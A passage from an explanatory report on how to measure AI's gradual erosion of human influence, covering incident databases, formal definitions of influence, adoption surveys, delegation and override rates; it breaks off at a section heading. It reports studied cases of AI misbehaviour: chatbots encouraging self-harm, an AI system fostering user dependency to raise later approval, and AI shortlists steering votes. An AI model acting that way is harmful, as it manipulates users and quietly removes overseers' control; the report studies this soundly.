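Mengesha and colleagues separate exposure from risk per conversation in an example about Americans who turn to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. They estimate from OpenAI's published figures and other data that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from about 60% to 33% even though reported incidents rose sixfold. The estimate applies one company's figures to all chatbots, and Mengesha and colleagues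 give only 59% probability to the interpretation that exposure grew while risk per conversation fell.

Even the count is unreliable. Removing duplicates and articles about general trends reduced the OECD monitor's 77 matching entries for 2025 to three individual cases.

Abraham and colleagues tested the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports, against California's records of driverless-car collisions. The state requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the monthly counts in the two sources had a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The database recorded no incidents in more than half of the months. The researchers also assigned each month to a phase, such as rapid expansion or a stable high level, and the two sources agreed on the phase only slightly more often than they would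 by chance.

News reports give a poor picture even of car crashes, which are sudden and visible, so they probably do worse with slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a reportable event. Coverage also depends on who is looking for incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examines 1,901 incidents, acknowledges that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, one research site supplies more records than any other source, and safeguards that worked seldom appear.

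For slow decline, the most important bias in incident counts comes from people getting used to AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. For example, a wrong decision is news when officials first let AI decide benefit claims, but an ordinary complaint ten years later. Reported incidents could therefore fall while people were losing influence, and a government that tracked only the count would conclude that things were improving.

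Incident databases still give a minimum count for many kinds of harm and a detailed account of how each incident happened. Calculating rates from them would require mandatory reporting and a measure of exposure, as California has for driverless cars. Existing requirements to report AI incidents in the European Union and California cover little of the AI in use. Even with perfect reporting, analysts would need to weight incidents by severity, and the total would measure the harm AI does rather than how much influence people still have.

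### Counting transitions across many units

Humanity is one unit, but it contains many agencies, firms and countries. Researchers could sort these into categories and count how often they move between them, as democracy researchers do with episodes of democratic decline. Abraham and colleagues propose a table of such movements for types of AI incident. In their hypothetical example, a type of harm that is currently rare has a 65% chance of staying rare over the forecast period and a 30% chance of expanding rapidly.

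The same arithmetic could apply to a government's offices. Suppose researchers follow 400 benefit offices for three years, regularly testing whether staff at each one could still process claims without AI. During that time, 24 offices lose the ability, on average halfway through, so the offices spend 1,164 office-years able to do the work and 36 unable. The rate of loss is 24 divided by 1,164, or about 2.1% per year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.3% to 3.1%.

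Recoveries would be just as informative. If none of the 24 offices regains the ability, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 3/36, or about 8% per year, on the recovery rate, so the average office would take at least 12 years to recover. A single office or a single world could not provide this measure of how reversible the loss is.

The method needs units that change independently, and offices that buy the same AI system don't. If one supplier serves 300 of the study's 400 offices, an update could disable the staff's old procedures in all 300 within a month. The effective sample size would then be closer to the handful of suppliers than to 400, and the true interval would be much wider. Countries have the same problem, since they use the same few models and compete in the same markets.

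The table also has to allow for recoveries. In Abraham and colleagues' proposed table, a harm in an early phase can only stay there or move forward. That may suit deepfakes, which they found settling at a high level without recovering, but in a study of human influence the same design would assume from the start that people cannot regain influence they have lost.

The rate for offices does not give the rate for humanity. Every office might lose the ability to work without AI while voters still controlled the government that ran the offices, or the offices might keep that ability while decisions moved elsewhere.

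### When the onset falls between two inspections

Counting transitions requires knowing when each one happened, which is rarely clear for slow changes. If an office passes a test in 2027 and fails it in 2029, it lost the ability at some point in between. Statisticians call this interval censoring, and it is common in medicine, where a patient may be healthy at one check-up and ill at the next.

The missing date does not prevent anyone from estimating a rate. If the rate of loss is a constant $\lambda$, the probability that an office is still able to do the work after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The probability that it passes an inspection at time $L$ and fails the next one at time $R$ is the difference:

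$$e^{-\lambda L} - e^{-\lambda R}$$

An office that passes every inspection contributes the probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the time of its last inspection. Researchers multiply the probabilities for all the offices and choose the $\lambda$ that makes the product largest.

Suppose inspectors visit 100 offices after ten years and find that 60 have lost the ability to do the work. If they treated each loss as happening on the day of the visit, they would count 60 losses in 1,000 office-years, or 6% per year. This is too low because many offices lost the ability years earlier, so the 1,000 office-years include time after the loss. The censored calculation sets $e^{-10\lambda}$ equal to 40%, the share that still have the ability, and gives about 9% per year. More frequent visits would make the two answers almost the same and would also show whether the rate was changing.

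The timing of inspections must not depend on the condition they look for. If inspectors visit only after a scandal, they will see mostly failing offices and overestimate the failure rate. The estimate will be too low if offices can postpone tests they expect to fail.

Inspections can narrow down when a decline began, even though they can't produce a rate for humanity as a whole. If a survey found people's influence intact in 2030 and clearly reduced in 2035, the decline began between those years, by the survey's standard. Annual surveys would narrow the range to a year. But inspections can date an onset this way only if it comes after the first inspection. If an office fails its first test, or a society's influence is already low when first measured, we can tell only that the decline began earlier.

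## Defining human influence so that it can be measured

Inspectors can find out when people lost influence only if they know what to look for. Kulveit and colleagues trace influence to people's votes, purchases and work, but do not give a unit for measuring it. Other researchers have proposed more exact definitions, and one simple case shows how they differ.

A benefits official handles 1,000 claims a year. An AI system recommends paying or refusing each claim, and the official can approve or overrule the recommendation. Over the year, the official approves all 1,000 recommendations. A careful official who read every file and agreed every time could have this record, but so could a passive official who never opened one. A useful definition of influence should distinguish between them, because automatic approval could have replaced the passive official without changing any decision.

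### Who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report, define influence through groups. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions together. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a decision if its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if it would lose this power as soon as any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

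- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups can settle which decisions;
- the size of the minimal coalitions;
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, or how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems.

Take a committee of five that decides by majority vote. Any three members can settle a decision, and there are ten ways to pick three members from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems take over some of the seats, there are still ten, but their composition changes:

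| Seats held by AI | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, people still hold 60% of the seats, but only one of the ten minimal coalitions is all human, so the three people can decide without an AI vote only if they all agree. With three AI members, the AI systems can decide without any human votes.

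Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement. A second pathway, human disenfranchisement, removes people without replacing them. If two of the five people leave, any two of the remaining three can settle a decision. Every minimal coalition is still all human, so the loss is measured by coalition size, which falls from three to two. If only one person is left, social choice theorists call that person a dictator, which *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) defines as the sole member of a decisive coalition.

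The end state in the model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. Today, different groups settle different matters: voters choose governments, courts decide cases and parents pick their children's schools. In the end state, one group would settle all of these, including who gets to decide, so nobody outside it could vote to change the arrangement. But a committee that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, made up of all its members, and each of them has influence through a veto. Analysts therefore have to read the three metrics together.

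Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military operations and critical infrastructure. The effect of such a rule would depend on its wording. On the five-seat committee, requiring at least one person in every decisive coalition would allow two AI members, while requiring a majority of people in every decisive coalition would allow only one.

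The table also assumes that all members vote independently. If two AI members run on the same model and always vote alike, they decide every question on which the three people disagree. That would be 75% of questions if each person is equally likely to vote yes or no.

A bigger limitation is that the careful and the passive official get the same score. In both cases the official's signature settles each claim, so there is one minimal coalition, with one human member. An analyst could record the AI system as the real decision-maker in the passive official's office, but would first need to know that the official was passive. Coleman (1968) pointed out in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* that analysing the power that rules confer is useful but doesn't predict behaviour. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) similarly separates formal authority from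 effective influence, and warns that people may have to answer for outcomes they could not meaningfully control.

### Choosing the options instead of voting

The model's third pathway is agenda control, Boudreaux's term for AI shaping which options people see. It can change a vote's result without changing who votes.

Suppose a committee of five people has to choose between a park, a school and a clinic for a plot of land. Two members rank the park first, then the school, then the clinic. Two rank the school first, then the clinic, then the park. One ranks the clinic first, then the park, then the school. An AI system draws up the shortlist and leaves out one option:

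- if it leaves out the clinic, the park beats the school by three votes to two;
- if it leaves out the park, the school beats the clinic by four to one;
- if it leaves out the school, the clinic beats the park by three to two.

The AI system can therefore produce any of the three results, even though everyone votes freely and honestly and the committee still has ten minimal coalitions, all made up of humans.

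To capture this influence, analysts have to model the shortlist as part of the decision. A project then needs a place on the list as well as three votes. There are still ten minimal coalitions for approving a project, but each now consists of three people and the AI system. If any three members could add a project to the list, the all-human coalitions would return. That right would help little if the members didn't know which projects were missing. Agenda control could affect even the careful official if the AI system chooses which documents go into the file.

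RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. An audit that counted only votes would miss influence over which options were shortlisted for the vote.

### The goals a person could still achieve

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures a person's power by the number of goals the person could achieve. The measure covers a wide range of possible goals rather than the person's actual ones, which change and are hard to identify. Heitzig and Potham designed it as an objective for AI systems to pursue, but it also serves as a definition of influence.

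For each possible goal $g$, let $C_g$ be the probability that the person would achieve it if they wanted it, with a discount for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

Someone who can choose with certainty between two goals has one bit of power, and someone who can choose between eight has three. The exponent, for which Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, gives more weight to goals a person can reach reliably. Their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The tosses offer four outcomes, each reachable with a probability of one half. Squaring these probabilities and adding them gives 4 × ¼ = 1, which is zero bits of power.

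For a single claim, the official has two possible goals, to pay it or to refuse it. The careful official could achieve either goal and has one bit. The passive official accepts whatever the AI system recommends, so they would achieve one goal with probability 1 and the other with probability 0, which gives zero bits. An official who would overrule the system in 30% of the cases where they wanted the other outcome has $\log_2(1 + 0.3^2)$, or about 0.12 bits.

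An older measure, which information theorists call empowerment, would give both officials one bit. It looks at how much a person's actions could affect the world if used as well as possible, and the override button works in both offices. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* illustrates the problem with such formal measures using the example of a remote control for the universe, which gives you little power if you don't know what the buttons do.

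Heitzig and Potham can tell the officials apart because they model how people behave with limited information and attention. But someone has to supply that model, and 1,000 approvals do not show what the passive official would have done if they had wanted a different result. The score also depends on how finely analysts divide the goals. Splitting "pay the claim" into "pay by bank transfer" and "pay by cheque" raises the careful official's power from 1 bit to about 1.6, although nothing in the office has changed. Scores are therefore comparable over time only if the list of goals stays the same.

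To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives more weight to those who have little. In its simplest version,

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-I_h}$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$. Two people with three bits each have a combined score of 2. If one of them has all six bits and the other has none, the score is about zero. This formula would register a few people using AI to gain power over everyone else, which the composition of coalitions would miss, since their members would all be human.

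### The value a person gains or loses by taking advice

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an AI system that can only give advice. The user follows the advice in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of decisions and otherwise acts as they would have done alone. The index of disempowerment at time $t$ is

$$\text{Dis}_t = V_{\text{alone}} - V_t$$

Here $V_{\text{alone}}$ is the value the person could have attained at the start without the adviser, and $V_t$ is the value they can expect at time $t$ with the adviser. Both use the goals the person had at the start. The index is positive if the adviser has made the person worse off and negative if it has helped. Oberman splits it into three parts:

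$$\text{Dis}_t = \text{displacement} + \text{channel loss} - \text{credit for helpful advice}$$

Displacement is the damage that has already happened, such as savings lost on a bad investment. The channel loss is the drop in what the person could still guarantee for themselves if the advice turned bad. The credit is how much better the actual advice is than that worst case.

Suppose the official would decide 90 out of 100 claims correctly alone, and the AI system gets 95 right. The passive official follows every recommendation and so also gets 95 right. The index is 90 − 95 = −5, which counts as a gain. However, a faulty system could now make all 100 decisions wrong. The guaranteed number of correct decisions has fallen from 90 to zero, so the channel loss is 90. With no displacement and a credit of 95, the total is again −5.

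An official who ignored the AI system would have an index of zero, which looks worse than the passive official's −5. The channel loss would also be zero, because bad advice couldn't affect the decisions. The total therefore measures how well things are going, and the channel loss measures how much depends on the AI system continuing to give good advice. Oberman's model leaves out people who use advice to form their own judgement, so the careful official fits it only roughly.

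Oberman also gives an example of how reliance could grow. An AI system tries to maximise users' approval over time, and it can give either the most useful answer or a slightly less useful one that makes the user more dependent. The second kind gets less approval now, but dependent users give higher ratings later. After each such answer, the user hands over to the system 1% of the decisions they still make independently. With Oberman's numbers, a system that plans ahead would give these answers for 64 rounds, until the user followed its advice 47% of the time. If every conversation ended after 15 rounds and reliance then returned to zero, the strategy would never increase total approval, but with 16 rounds it would. A safety check on the first day would find no reliance in either case, so researchers would have to measure $\varepsilon$ repeatedly.

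Oberman acknowledges that the index leaves out changes in people's goals and the loss of skills through disuse. If the official's accuracy without AI fell from 90 to 75, the index would still use 90 as the baseline. An office's ability to work without AI therefore needs its own measure.

### Setting and changing goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. It lists four requirements: people must be able to set and reset goals; they need a working loop of observing, deciding and acting; they need enough capacity to deal with disturbances; and the parts of an organisation must pursue goals that fit those of the whole. The paper also distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do. For example, if an official can correct errors but never does, the office's effective capacity to correct them is zero.

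Whether people are in control then depends on which people and which goals are in question. The passive official has no control over individual claims, but the ministry may still control the benefit as a whole if it checks the results and can change the rules that the AI system applies. A practical test is whether decisions change as intended after parliament raises the income limit for the benefit.

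Under this definition, people could seem to stay in control by wanting less. If people gave up the goals that AI systems blocked, they might still achieve all the goals they had left. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* counts a drift towards worse goals as a failure, but then someone has to judge which goals are worse. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by counting all the goals people could have.

### Present influence and permanent loss

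A low score on any of these measures could be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore uses two quantities. $H$ describes people's present influence on a scale from 0 to 1. $Q$ is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of influence, given that a particular hazardous process has begun.

$H$ and $Q$ can change independently. An office that lets AI decide every claim during a one-year trial while keeping its experienced staff has little present influence but a good chance of getting it back. An office that overrules its AI system every day has a high $H$, but its $Q$ is low if it has stopped training new staff and signed a contract it can't leave.

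$H$ describes a current state, so researchers could in principle measure it every year, although Sienicki and Sienicki offer no calibrated scale. $Q$ is a forecast, and for humanity as a whole it is as hard to check as Critch's. Even a very low $Q$ wouldn't show that an irreversible loss had already happened. Showing that would take evidence that recovery was no longer realistic.

### Telling agreement from deference

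Telling the careful official from the passive one requires knowing what each would have done if the AI system had recommended something else. Counting the decisions that involve AI doesn't show this, and neither does confirming that an official took part. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, and that someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without using judgement does not provide it.

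One approach is to examine reviewers' working conditions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that only look like control, and proposes checking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. Such checks can rule out human influence but can't confirm it. An official with 20 seconds per claim cannot have read the file, but one with an hour may not have read it either.

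The forum post on measuring disempowerment suggests a more direct test, which is to send overseers cases they should flag. Managers could slip 50 wrong recommendations into the official's 1,000 claims. The passive official would approve all 50, while the careful official would catch most. A comment under the post warns that such tests tend to use errors that are easy to anticipate. The tests can also miss failures caused by the institution, such as when staff notice an error but keep quiet because they fear liability.

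Planted errors work only when there is a right answer. For judgement calls, researchers can randomise what the AI system recommends. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) did this with 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect from data. Each specialist analysed a dataset with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, the agent argued for one of two defensible options, chosen by a coin toss the specialists didn't know about. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

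Switching the agent's preference changed a specialist's probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points. In Oberman's terms, $\varepsilon$ is about 72% if we count both the people the agent persuaded and those who simply went along. The essay *human empowerment in an ai society* defines disempowerment partly as a loss of causal influence over decisions, which experiments like this one can measure directly.

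More than half of the specialists rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, but when they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Surveys that ask officials whether they feel in control could therefore miss much of the influence they have lost. The agent argued honestly for options that were all defensible, so following it wasn't necessarily a mistake. A study of 50 people doing one task also can't show how often officials defer in their everyday work, where they may know the subject better or have less time to think.

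## Measuring AI's share of decisions and economic activity

An experiment with 50 specialists can show how often people follow an AI agent on one task. Measuring AI's influence on a whole economy requires data on millions of decisions, but most of the available data measure something simpler.

Kulveit and colleagues propose economic indicators that include AI's share of GDP (a country's total output), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. Their cultural indicators include AI's share of widely consumed content and how common it is for people to have close relationships with AI. For governments, they include the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and the complexity of new laws, since people struggle to control laws they can't understand.

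The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers metrics and news about gradual disempowerment, and the bank Goldman Sachs publishes a regular AI Adoption Tracker. The forum post *I started with a workplace question* calls for more direct indicators of how often AI shapes consequential decisions and how much influence people keep over those decisions. Official statistics mostly record whether people use AI at all.

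### Who uses AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% had in the newest results. Firms have tended to underestimate how much they will use AI, and use is now 2.3 percentage points above what they predicted six months ago.

The Census Bureau's survey shows the level of AI use more clearly than the trend, because its question has changed twice. Until November 2025, it asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI in any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026, and much of that jump came from the new question. The wording changed again in October 2026, after an executive order, and the survey now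 asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) traces both changes. The November 2025 wording lasted less than a year, but dating the onset of a decline requires a question that stays the same for decades.

Other surveys produce very different figures for the same country. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025. One found that 18% of firms use AI, another that 41% of workers do, and the third that 78% of the workforce has an employer that has adopted it. Allen thinks the figures differ mainly because the surveys count different units. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ only 27% of workers, and large firms use AI the most. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises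 the Census figure from 18% to 32%, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports the results of Gallup polls that ask employees how often they use AI. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) instead looks at what businesses buy. The table also includes a survey of workers from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column republished by the US think tank Equitable Growth.

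| What the figure counts (US) | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% | Late 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| The same, for firms with 250 or more employees | 41% | October 2026 | Willison |
| Businesses that paid for an AI product | Over 50% | September 2026 | St. Louis Fed |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% | May 2026 | Equitable Growth |
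| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Third quarter 2026 | Kemp |
| Employees who use AI at work every day | 16% | Third quarter 2026 | Kemp |
| Workforce at firms that have adopted AI | 78% | November 2025 | Allen |

These figures for AI adoption range from 16% to 78%, and a headline could correctly report any of them. None distinguishes a firm that uses AI to check spelling from one that uses it to choose whom to hire.

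Surveys of how deeply people use AI find that most use is shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. In the survey in the Equitable Growth column, workers see the ten most important tasks in their occupation and report which ones they do and which ones AI helps with. For fewer than 3% of tasks, more than half of the people who do the task use AI for it.

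Averages also hide heavy users. In *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a US survey of 38,375 adults, 55% of workers did not use AI regularly, while 9% accounted for more than half of the hours that people said AI saved them. If those 9% include the people who run companies and ministries, AI could have a large influence on major decisions even if average use is low. Lazer and colleagues did find that the time savings rise steeply with seniority.

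### What people could hand over

Use by itself doesn't mean that anyone has handed over a task. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, estimate how many tasks people could hand over. They had two language models rate 18,796 descriptions of work tasks on a four-step scale:

- no meaningful role, where an AI agent can't do or speed up any substantial part of the task;
- augmentation, where a person does the task with AI's help at each step;
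- partial delegation, where an agent completes substantial parts alone, but a person must do at least one essential step or check the work;
- full delegation, where a person only assigns the task and accepts the result.

The researchers then weighted the ratings by how many people do each job in 146 countries. In the resulting Agent Delegability Index for October 2026, 35.2% of the world's task time goes to tasks that could be at least partly delegated to AI, and 2.5% to tasks that could be fully delegated. Because the first figure counts all the time people spend on partly delegable tasks, it doesn't mean that AI could do 35.2% of the world's work.

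The share is 48.7% in high-income countries and 22.5% in low-income ones, where more people work in farming and crafts, jobs in which an agent without a body is of little use. Other barriers are legal responsibility, the need for personal trust, and access to data or places. For example, AI can speed up a radiology report, but a licensed radiologist still has to sign it.

A person who rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the language models' answers agreed with them closely, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This eases the concern that it is circular for language models to rate what language models can do. A bigger limitation is that the index describes what is technically possible, regardless of what employers or the law permit. It correlates strongly with older scores of how much AI could speed up each occupation (0.93), but less with how much people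 in those occupations use AI (0.69).

The Equitable Growth column reports that models of AI's potential predict 61% of medical secretaries would use it, but only about 17% do, perhaps because they handle private records. It also reports that 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about twice the predicted share. A forecast of lost influence based only on technical potential could therefore be far too high or too low for particular jobs.

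### What people do hand over

Conversation records show what people ask AI to do. In *From Information to Delegation*, Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million messages that 6,304 people in the US and India sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025. They sorted the conversations about financial services by how much authority the user gave the AI system. In "Inform" conversations, users asked for facts, such as a tax allowance. In "Shape" conversations, they asked for analysis or advice, such as which mortgage to choose. In "Act" conversations, they asked the AI system to carry out a task, such as a transfer.

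In the US, 63.5% of these conversations included a request to inform, 58.6% a request to shape and 0.3% a request to act. In India, the shares were 72.1%, 49.7% and 0.1%. Each country's shares add up to more than 100% because one conversation can include more than one type of request. Almost no users asked AI to choose a financial product and buy it for them.

The 0.3% is a rough figure. The users were paid volunteers and younger than the general population. Real requests to act were so rare that the researchers had a language model write most of the "Act" examples they used to train their classifier. A classifier that wrongly labelled 3 in 1,000 conversations as "Act" would produce 0.3% even if no user had asked the AI to act. The data are also more than a year old, and AI agents have improved a lot since then.

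A more basic problem with treating 0.3% as the share of financial decisions that people delegate is that the records don't show what users did after closing the chat. Someone who asks a chatbot which fund to buy, and then buys it without looking at any others, has let AI decide even though they placed the order themselves. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) defines delegation as adopting an AI system's recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or deliberation. By that definition, some of the "Shape" conversations led to delegation and some didn't, depending on what the users did next. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that most existing studies measure willingness or self-reported use, and that nobody knows how widespread delegation in this strong sense is.

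The Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with the company's model Claude, gives a higher figure for work of all kinds. In its September 2025 edition, users handed over a complete task with little back-and-forth in 39% of conversations, up from 27% about eight months earlier. Claude's users do a lot of programming, where a mistake is usually easier to undo than a bad investment. The two studies' figures may therefore differ because the stakes are different, as well as the methods.

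### AI's share of output

National statistics offices could not look up AI's share of GDP, though it sounds like the most objective of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose. National accounts divide income mainly between workers and the owners of businesses and capital. When an AI system replaces an accountant, the former salary becomes profit for the firm or revenue for the AI supplier, and the accounts don't identify it as AI's contribution. The accounts do show what firms spend on AI. Lichtenberg reports that US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. But this is spending on building AI, which could be high even if AI makes very few decisions.

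Counts of jobs lost to AI depend on what employers choose to announce. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. In a separate count, announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. AI's real effect on jobs seems unlikely to have fallen by 97% in five months. Bonney and colleagues found that only 2% of firms using AI reported cutting jobs because of it, while 66% used it to help workers with their tasks.

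Shares of code and text are closer to direct measurements, but they depend on what is counted in the total. In June 2024, Google's researchers reported that AI completed half of the characters in the company's code. Four months later, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated more than a quarter of new code. The researchers had divided the characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of accepted and hand-typed characters. That total left out anything programmers pasted in, which probably explains much of the gap. AI's share of code has risen a great deal since then, but new figures are just as hard to interpret without knowing what the total includes.

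Researchers can gauge how much text AI produces by comparing how often certain words appeared before and after chatbots arrived. Liang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* to estimate that AI had written or heavily edited up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024. They could not tell who had decided what each release would announce, since a manager might dictate every point and let AI phrase it, or might ask AI what the company should say.

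### Decisions on record

Some organisations record how they reach each decision, so analysts can count automated decisions instead of asking people to estimate them. Upstart, a US lending company, reported in 2025 that it had fully automated about 90% of the loans on its platform, from application to funding. When online platforms remove or restrict a user's post, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to report the decision to a public database and state whether they automated it. By 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission was citing estimates that high-frequency traders, who rely on fast computer programs, accounted for half or more of share trading volume.

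These records avoid many of the problems of surveys, but they exist only where firms or regulators chose to keep them. Those areas tend to involve many similar decisions, which are also the easiest to automate. Nobody keeps a comparable register of how cabinets decide on wars or boards on mergers. Extrapolating from loans to the whole economy would therefore probably overstate AI's share of decisions.

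The records also don't separate AI from older software. A trade would count as automated whether it was made by a program following a fixed rule from 2010 or by a modern system that works out its own strategy. But the person who wrote the fixed rule chose what the program would do, while the modern system leaves much less for people to choose.

### Weighting decisions by their stakes

A share by count gives every decision equal weight. Suppose a city's purchasing department makes 1,000 decisions a year, of which 900 are worth $100 each and 100 are worth $10,000 each. An AI system makes 800 of the small decisions and 5 of the large ones. Its share by count is 805 out of 1,000, or 80.5%.

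The department spends $90,000 on the small purchases and $1,000,000 on the large ones, for a total of $1,090,000. The AI system decides on $80,000 of the small purchases and $50,000 of the large ones, so its share by value is $130,000 out of $1,090,000, or 11.9%. A newspaper could truthfully report that AI makes four out of five of the city's purchasing decisions, and officials could truthfully reply that people control 88% of the money.

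Now suppose the AI system also drew up the list of options for 90 of the large purchases, including the 5 it decided itself. If drawing up the options counts as deciding, because controlling the agenda gives power over the decision, the AI system's share by value is 980,000 divided by 1,090,000, or 89.9%. The difference from the previous figure comes entirely from the change in definition.

Both definitions are extreme, because a shortlist influences a choice without fully determining it. A general formula gives each decision $i$ a weight $w_i$ for its importance and a number $a_i$ between 0 and 1 for the AI system's influence over the result:

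$$\text{AI's share} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For the decisions that the AI system makes alone, $a_i$ is 1. For the 85 large purchases where it only drew up the list, an analyst could estimate $a_i$ with an experiment that randomly varies the list. If changing the list changed the purchase in 30% of cases, those 85 decisions would add $255,000 (30% of $850,000), and the AI system's share would be 35.3%. Anyone who publishes a share should say which values of $a_i$ they assumed, because the share in this case can range from 11.9% to 89.9% depending on those values.

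Choosing the weights also takes judgement. Weighting decisions by money is convenient, but refusing a $100 emergency payment to someone with no savings may matter more than choosing between two $10,000 printers. Decisions that are hard to undo, such as demolishing a building, arguably deserve more weight than their price suggests. Small decisions can also add up to a large one. If the AI system buys from the same supplier in all 800 small purchases, it has in effect made one $80,000 decision, though an official who can change the purchasing rule still has a say in all of them.

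### What an override rate reveals

For decisions that people and AI make together, the override rate is the share of AI recommendations that people reject. Many organisations could calculate it from records they already keep. It seems like a natural estimate of human influence, but it mixes the quality of the advice with the attention of the people checking it:

$$r = e\,c + (1-e)\,f$$

Here $r$ is the override rate, $e$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ is the share of wrong recommendations that people reject, and $f$ is the share of correct recommendations that they reject.

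Suppose staff at two benefit offices never reject a correct AI recommendation. In the first office, the AI system is wrong in 10% of cases and staff catch a fifth of the errors. In the second, it is wrong in 2% of cases and staff catch every error. Both offices have an override rate of 2%, but the first lets through 80 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims and the second lets through none.

In practice, override rates range from almost 0% to almost 100%. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could receive. Officials could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the organisation AlgorithmWatch. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the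 warnings.

The low Polish rate is a reason to suspect that officials were approving results automatically, though a very accurate system could also explain it. The doctors' high rate doesn't show careful judgement either, because software that warns about everything trains people to dismiss warnings without reading them, including the few that matter. If a government set a minimum override rate to protect human influence, officials might reject good advice to meet the target.

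To make an override rate informative, an organisation needs to estimate $e$ separately. For example, a second team can decide a random sample of cases without seeing what the AI system recommended. Comparing its answers with those of the AI system and the first team gives estimates of how often the AI system was wrong and how often the first team noticed. The second team will also make mistakes, and it needs the files the AI system worked from, because otherwise it can't spot an error caused by a document the system left out. The comparison would still show whether a falling override rate meant better advice or less attention, at least for decisions that have a right answer.

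### When heavy use gives people more influence

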